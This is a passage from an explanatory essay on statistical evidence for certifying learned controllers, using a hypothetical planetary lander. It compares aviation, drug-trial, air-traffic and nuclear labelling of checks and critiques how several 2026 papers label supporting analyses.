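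Flight trials can't establish a risk of one in a million. EASA notes that applicants have typically flown about 100 landings, and a clean record of 100 only rules out failure rates above 3%. The trials serve to check the simulator. Applicants aim to fly in winds up to the full limit used in the simulation. If they don't encounter such winds, they may ask EASA to accept at least four landings at 80% of the limit or more, provided that the flights match the simulation and leave satisfactory margins. Trial pilots also fly individual landings with deliberate errors, such as an approach 10 knots too fast. In *Autoland Tests* (2023), Airbus likewise describes using flights to validate the simulator, then using the simulator to complete the full assessment.

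Even in a simulator, establishing a failure probability of one in a million by counting takes about three million runs without a failure. *A Civilian Aircraft Landing Challenge* (Biannic and Boada-Bauxell, 2016), a public test problem from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, uses 2,000 landings. It fits a normal distribution to each touchdown measurement and reads the small probabilities from the fitted curve. In a normal distribution, a probability of one in a million corresponds to 4.75 standard deviations above the mean, well beyond almost everything in the sample.

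The result therefore depends on the shape of the curve. If the touchdown distance followed a logistic distribution, which is also bell-shaped but has heavier tails, the probability beyond 4.75 standard deviations would be about 180 times higher. There would still be a 70% chance that 2,000 landings included none that far out.

This extrapolation is a bigger problem for a learned controller. An engineer can justify fitting a smooth curve to an autopilot's landings if its response changes smoothly with the wind. But a network that fails in a narrow band of conditions can produce ordinary-looking touchdowns and a separate, rare group of crashes that the fitted curve doesn't represent. If the band covers one landing in 10,000, which is a hundred times the acceptable average risk, 2,000 random landings have an 82% chance of missing it. The two risk definitions still apply to learned controllers,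 but the extrapolation from 2,000 landings needs separate support.

According to Biannic and Boada-Bauxell, when an autopilot fails a limit-risk test, the designer can either improve the control law for the critical variable, which may make it worse for another, or narrow the range of conditions in which the airline may use the system. In 2016, the A320 could land automatically in crosswinds of up to 20 knots and the A380 in up to 30. If the lander failed in a named scenario, its developer could also narrow the permitted conditions, for example by restricting flights to lighter winds.

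### Which protocol should lead

**When the worst case is known**, named scenarios are the better choice, especially if each run takes a lot of time or money. EASA accepts this approach for systems in which the pilot lands by following a head-up display. An applicant who has shown that wind strength is the most critical factor can replace the probability calculation with 80 simulator approaches at the limiting wind, from eight directions, as long as the crew abandons no more than 20% of them. A developer limited to ten runs should also use them on severe scenarios, because the failure rate could still be as high as 26% after ten random runs without a failure.

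**A known distribution of conditions** is a reason to use many seeds, if that many runs are practical. Developers can estimate a distribution for aircraft from weather records and loading data, but nobody has such records for the first lander on a new planet. Without a distribution, the developer can still report a separate rate for each named condition.

Frequent retraining is a reason to prefer evidence about the training method only when nobody can test each new controller, for example because every test needs a hundred real landings or the controller learns in service. The ten retrainings in the illustrative project would be far too few to support an approval based on such evidence.

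When runs take little time or compute, the order of the tests can still save work. The developer flies the twelve scenarios before the 59 seeds, since a crash in a scenario makes the remaining flights unnecessary. If a seed produces a crash, the developer adds that flight to the named scenarios for later versions. A pass in one protocol shouldn't cancel a failure in another. A lander that survives 59 random flights but crashes with ice on its sensor still needs a repair or a restriction on where it may fly.

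## How checks outside the licensing evidence are labelled

A lander's approval might rest on 59 clean flights, but the developer's report usually also includes supporting checks, such as replays on another computer, flights in stronger wind, a few retrainings, or a mathematical bound. If the report mixes these with the licensing evidence, readers have to guess which results could have stopped the approval.

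Readers may take a favourable check as proof of something it didn't test. Liu (2026), in *Auditability Is Not One Property*, trained eight networks separately on CartPole, a toy problem in which the controller pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, and summarised each network's behaviour as a list of simple rules. On average, 56% of the rules in any two lists appeared in both, but on fresh states the two networks chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, which is no better than chance. An assessor who saw only the overlap in rules could easily conclude, wrongly, that the networks behave alike.

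A developer can also dismiss an unfavourable check as informal. Suppose the lander completes its 59 flights, and an engineer then runs 200 more in the same conditions out of curiosity. The lander crashes on 20 of them, and the developer leaves out all 200 because they weren't in the test plan. The extra flights are still evidence that the failure rate is above 5%, because a lander that fails 5% of flights would have less than a 1% chance of crashing 20 or more times in 200.

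### Labels from drug trials, air traffic and nuclear review

Drug regulators have a set of labels for analyses in ICH E9(R1), a guideline that the International Council for Harmonisation adopted in 2019. The labels build on the *estimand*, an exact definition of the treatment effect that a trial is designed to measure. The *main* analysis estimates this effect. A *sensitivity* analysis estimates the same effect under a different assumption. For example, the main analysis may assume that patients who dropped out would have done as well as similar patients who stayed, while a sensitivity analysis assumes they would have done worse. A *supplementary* analysis is any other analysis that helps people understand the effect, and it generally carries less weight.

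The guideline recommends changing assumptions in a structured way. If an analyst changes several at once, nobody can tell which one altered the result.

The UK Civil Aviation Authority's safety requirements for air traffic services, CAP 670, distinguish *direct* from *backing* evidence about software. Direct evidence concerns the software's behaviour and can come from tests, analysis or experience in service. Backing evidence shows that the direct evidence is trustworthy, for example by confirming that the test equipment works and that the tested version is the one installed. A matching hash is backing evidence for the lander's flights, because without a match the flights may have been made with a different controller.

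In nuclear reviews, the regulator sometimes recalculates part of the applicant's analysis. NRC staff do this with TRACE, the agency's own program for simulating reactor accidents, and call the result a *confirmatory calculation*. The approval still rests on the applicant's analysis. Close agreement makes a gross error in the applicant's model less likely. If the results differ, the staff can ask the applicant to explain the difference or correct the analysis, though the error may be in the staff's model.

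| Label | Example for the lander | What a good result lets the reader conclude | What a bad result puts in doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 59 flights with wind from the site's records | The failure rate is below 5%, given the stated assumptions | The claim itself |
| Sensitivity analysis | The same test with more frequent gusts | The conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption | The claim, if the changed assumption is plausible |
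| Supplementary analysis | Average fuel use | Something extra about the lander | Usually not the main claim |
| Direct evidence | Any test flight | How the lander behaves in the tested conditions | The lander |
| Backing evidence | Matching hashes and replays | The flights happened as reported | Every result that relies on those records |
| Confirmatory calculation | The assessor's own simulator | A gross modelling error is less likely | One of the two models |

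The drug-trial labels depend on what the analyst changed, the air-traffic labels on whether the evidence concerns the product or the test, and the nuclear label on who did the work. One check can therefore have several labels. If an assessor flies the lander in gustier wind on a separate simulator, the flights are a sensitivity analysis, direct evidence and a confirmatory calculation. A developer who uses a single word should at least say which of these meanings it has.

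### How recent papers label their checks

In *Contract-Explicit Evaluation*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) studied programs that extract relations from text, not controllers. They declared in advance that the main result would come from the first released run of each program. They also report the average across runs as a sensitivity analysis, and warn that the two results aren't interchangeable. By the drug-trial definition, "supplementary" would be a better label for the average, because an average over several trainings is a different quantity from the score of one trained program.

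*AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) studied a controller for a simulated robot arm. A small network drives the arm, and a monitor hands control to a larger network when it predicts a failure. The main result uses one simulator draw for each of 700 combinations of task and seed. The small network failed on 646 of them when it drove alone. With the monitor, the arm succeeded on 10.1% of those 646, compared with 4.6% when the handovers did not depend on the monitor. The monitor therefore raised the success rate by 5.4 percentage points.

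The simulator doesn't behave identically on different machines, and 212 of the 700 combinations had run on more than one. Chen picked one available draw at random for each combination, recalculated the gap, and repeated this 2,000 times. The gap was always positive, but its median was 2.5 points, less than half the headline figure. The headline figure still comes from the single draw, and Chen calls the redraws that figure's "sensitivity band".

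Chen concludes that neither the sign nor the statistical significance of the advantage depends on the draw. The redraws support the claim about sign but not the one about significance. The smallest gap was 0.3 points, or at most two of the 700 episodes. Even if the methods differed on only those two episodes, the one-sided p-value would be 0.25.

The headline figure is also oddly high compared with the redraws. If the redraws are roughly normally distributed, a minimum of 0.3 points among 2,000 of them implies a standard deviation of about 0.6. The headline figure is then more than four standard deviations above the median, and a draw chosen at random would almost never be that high. Chen explains that a redraw can turn some of the small network's failures into successes, which removes them from the comparison. But a headline draw chosen at random would, on average, have lost as many failures.

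Readers need to know how the headline draw was selected, and should plan with 2.5 points rather than 5.4. The draw wasn't necessarily chosen for its result, because the machines may differ systematically.

Liu, whose networks control a cart and a swinging two-link arm, separates evidence into three layers. *Identification-bearing* measurements, such as agreement on fresh states, support claims about behaviour. *Diagnostic* measurements, such as rule statistics, help to explain that behaviour. *Operational-health* checks, such as exact replay, certify the records but not the controller. This last layer is close to backing evidence. Repeated replays in a deterministic simulator have zero variance, so a developer who reports their spread beside the spread of real test flights invites a false comparison.

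Liu also applies the label "exploratory" to a comparison on CartPole, in which a controller assembled from the eight rule lists beat a selected single network by 42 points. Liu had chosen that network after training, by a criterion that turned out to be weak. Four of the eight networks reached the maximum of 500 points, 294 more than the assembled controller. Without the label, a reader could easily take the 42-point lead as a success for the method.

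Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCC*, studied card-game players rather than physical controllers. Their method reduced the variance of comparisons between actions by 56%, measured over 100,000 comparisons. But in a check with three training seeds, which they call a diagnostic, ordinary sampling produced the player that was harder to exploit every time. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still win with all three seeds a quarter of the time, so the diagnostic is only weak evidence that the new method is worse. But it gives no reason to think that the lower variance led to better play.

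### A certificate tied to one seed

In *Factored Diffusion Policies*, Mitra, Yuceel and colleagues (2026) trained a network to plan flights for a simulated racing drone. The network refines random numbers into a flight path in 50 steps, and a conventional controller follows that path. Each task combines one of eight tracks with one of three gate sizes. They trained the network on 14 of the 20 feasible combinations and held out the other six. In the main evaluation, the drone passed 26 of the 30 gates on the held-out combinations.

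They also derive a certificate that limits how far the drone can stray from a reference flight. Once the effect of the starting position has died away, the limit is

R = (B · C · ε + w) / (1 − λ)

Here ε is the largest error in the network's output, C is how much the refinement steps amplify it, and B is how strongly an error in the planned path moves the drone. The term w covers noise and disturbances, and λ is the share of a deviation that remains after one time step. If the reference flight goes through the centre of every gate and R is smaller than half a gate's width, the drone is guaranteed to pass through every gate.

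Mitra and colleagues calculated C only for seed 0. They hadn't yet measured B, λ and w, so they used default values of 0.05, 0.9 and 0.01. With these values, R is below 1 metre, half the width of the widest gates, only if C · ε is below 1.8. The lowest C was 3.35 and the lowest ε was 1.20, so the product was at least 4. The smallest R was 2.46 metres, so the certificate failed on all 20 combinations.

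The paper therefore calls it a "robustness diagnostic", not a guarantee of success. That label is right, but the abstract still offers a "certificate" and omits that it failed everywhere, so someone who reads only the abstract will probably take it as proof.

They then recalculated C with ten seeds. The two averages in the first row below come from their individual figures.

| | 14 training combinations | 6 held-out combinations |
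|---|---|---|
| Average C | 7.4 | 31.1 |
| Range of C between combinations, each averaged over ten seeds | 5.0 to 24.4 | 10.5 to 59.6 |
| Standard deviation between seeds, divided by the mean | 0.40 to 1.07 | 0.43 to 5.16 |

Mitra and colleagues conclude that the certificate is stable on the training combinations and fragile on the held-out ones, where C reached the hundreds for some seeds. The higher held-out averages support a difference between the groups, but the difference in stability is less clear than Mitra and colleagues suggest, because C varies no more between seeds on three of the six held-out combinations than on many training combinations.

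Two of the held-out figures also can't be correct as described. The standard deviation of ten non-negative numbers is at most √10 (about 3.16) times their mean, but the table gives ratios of 5.16 and 3.61. Somebody should recheck the sweep before relying on the size of the effect.

The sweep undermines the single-seed certificate but doesn't affect the count of 26 gates. A value of C calculated at seed 0 applies to a drone that always starts from the same random numbers. A drone that draws new numbers for each plan needs a limit that holds for other seeds too. Like an inconclusive reachability analysis, a limit too wide to guarantee success doesn't show that the drone will fail. Mitra and colleagues reasonably call the certificate conservative on the held-out combinations, but then the test flights are the only support for the claim about those combinations.

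Another check in the same paper contradicts the main text more directly. In the main evaluation, the drone passed only one of three gates on the sixth track with narrow gates. A comparison network trained on this combination passed all three, so Mitra and colleagues attribute the drone's failure to poor generalisation. In an appendix check with five seeds, the comparison network passed none of the three gates, and there they attribute the failure to the limits of control or of the network's capacity.

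More training data could fix the problem if the cause is poor generalisation, but not if the conventional controller can't follow the path. The sensible response is to retest the same saved networks under one scoring rule and withdraw both explanations until the results agree.

### Should an adverse check be able to block approval?

The first argument against letting these checks block approval is that false alarms would reject good landers. If a good lander has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent checks, and any failure blocks approval, it is rejected about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). Developers would soon run fewer checks, so regulators would see less evidence. A fixed criterion also loses its meaning if an assessor can overrule it with whichever later analysis looks worst.

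*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) follows this reasoning. Its supporting analyses never change the verdict of the rule fixed beforehand, and it treats a weak result as a limitation to report. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), on a data-analysis program, is stricter. It ran its 80 test tasks once, and a difference they did not settle remains unresolved.

However, the developer often decides which tests count as licensing evidence. A developer who suspects that the lander can't cope with ice could list the ice test as a supporting check and get approval whatever its result. Also, whatever statistical rule is used, it would be absurd for an assessor who has watched the lander crash in ordinary conditions, and can replay the crash, to ignore it because it came from a supporting check.

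A crash that anyone can replay is a real failure, not a statistical false alarm, but it may be compatible with the approved failure rate. For example, one crash in 200 extra flights doesn't contradict a limit of 5%. The regulator still has to decide whether the cause is an avoidable weakness that needs a repair or a restriction.

A failed statistical check should delay approval but not be enough to deny it. The assessor can repeat the check with fresh seeds and act only if it fails again. With ten checks, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, this reduces the chance of wrongly rejecting a good lander from 40% to 2.5%. It also misses more faults, because a check that detects a fault 90% of the time will detect it twice in a row only 81% of the time.

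A failed backing check should suspend approval immediately, even if every flight succeeded. If the installed weights aren't the ones that were tested, the flight results don't apply to the installed controller and can't offset the failure. An inconclusive bound, such as the drone's certificate, shouldn't block approval unless the approval depended on it.

Sometimes a check defeats only part of a claim. Qin and Tong (2026), in *What Does an Evaluation License?*, rescored the results of attacks on three AI models in several documented ways. The same model was the most resistant each time, but the other two swapped places under some scoring rules, so only the claim about the most resistant model held, not the full ranking. Likewise, the lander's developer may have to give up a claim about strong wind but can still keep one about light wind.

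The developer and the regulator should agree on the consequence of an adverse result before anyone sees it. Chen fixed several such consequences in advance. For example, if the large network had needed to drive on more than half of the steps, Chen would have presented the work as a description of failures rather than as a successful controller. The share was 38%.

The wording of a condition matters as much as its timing. Lu and colleagues listed three outcomes that would refute their thesis. One was that a simpler method would wrongly declare fewer ties between programs than theirs did. A method that never declares ties met this condition, with no false ties against their method's seven. They report that the condition was met as written, but argue that they had meant only methods that do declare ties. They may well have meant that, but a safety trigger would do little to constrain a developer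 who could reinterpret it after the test.

Developers may also want to promote a supporting result that improves later. *The Unreported Variable* (2026), a study of data storage, counted a result as settled if it changed by less than 5% in the last step and varied by less than 10% between seeds. The change was 5.5% with three seeds, which was over the limit, and 3.1% with five. The paper reports the improvement but doesn't count it as a pass under the original rule, because the extra seeds were added after the rule was set.

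### A worked label for the lander

The label below shows the lander's licensing result beside two supporting checks. The site's records show gusts on 20% of flights. The developer froze the weights on 3 March, and all seeds come from a public random number drawn on 10 March.

| Field | Licensing result | Gust check | Second-computer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | This lander fails less than 5% of flights at the site | The same claim holds if gusts are twice as common as the records show | The 59 results don't depend on the computer |
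| What varied | Push, wind and sensor noise | Push, wind and sensor noise, with gusts on 40% of flights | Processor and number of threads |
| What stayed fixed | Weights, simulator and definition of a crash | Weights, simulator and definition of a crash | Weights, simulator settings and all 59 sets of conditions |
| Seeds, and when chosen | 59 seeds, from the draw on 10 March | 181 new seeds, from the same draw | The same 59 seeds as the licensing result |
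| Criterion | No crashes | At most 4 crashes | The same outcome on every flight |
| Status | Licensing evidence | Supporting check: sensitivity | Supporting check: backing |
| Action after an adverse result | No approval; the developer repairs the lander and applies again | The assessor repeats the check once with fresh seeds; after a second failure, the developer repairs the lander or supplies better wind records | Approval waits until the developer finds the cause and the assessor reviews every changed flight |

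The gust check uses 181 flights so that the 95% upper bound on the crash rate stays below 5% with up to four crashes. A lander that crashes on 1% of these gustier flights would fail the check about 4% of the time, and fail it twice in a row about 0.1% of the time. Allowing a repeat also makes it easier for a bad lander to pass. One that crashes on 5% of flights would pass at least one of the two attempts almost 10% of the time, which is tolerable only because it must also complete the 59 licensing flights without a crash.

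The status line matters most when the results are mixed. If the lander fails 1% of flights in both sets of conditions, there is a 43% chance that it will crash at least once in the 59 licensing flights and still pass the gust check. The developer will then want to swap the two columns, and can reasonably argue that the gust check is larger and its conditions are harsher. The gust check would have been good licensing evidence if the developer had chosen it before 10 March. Swapping the columns after the results are in would let a bad lander qualify by passing either test.
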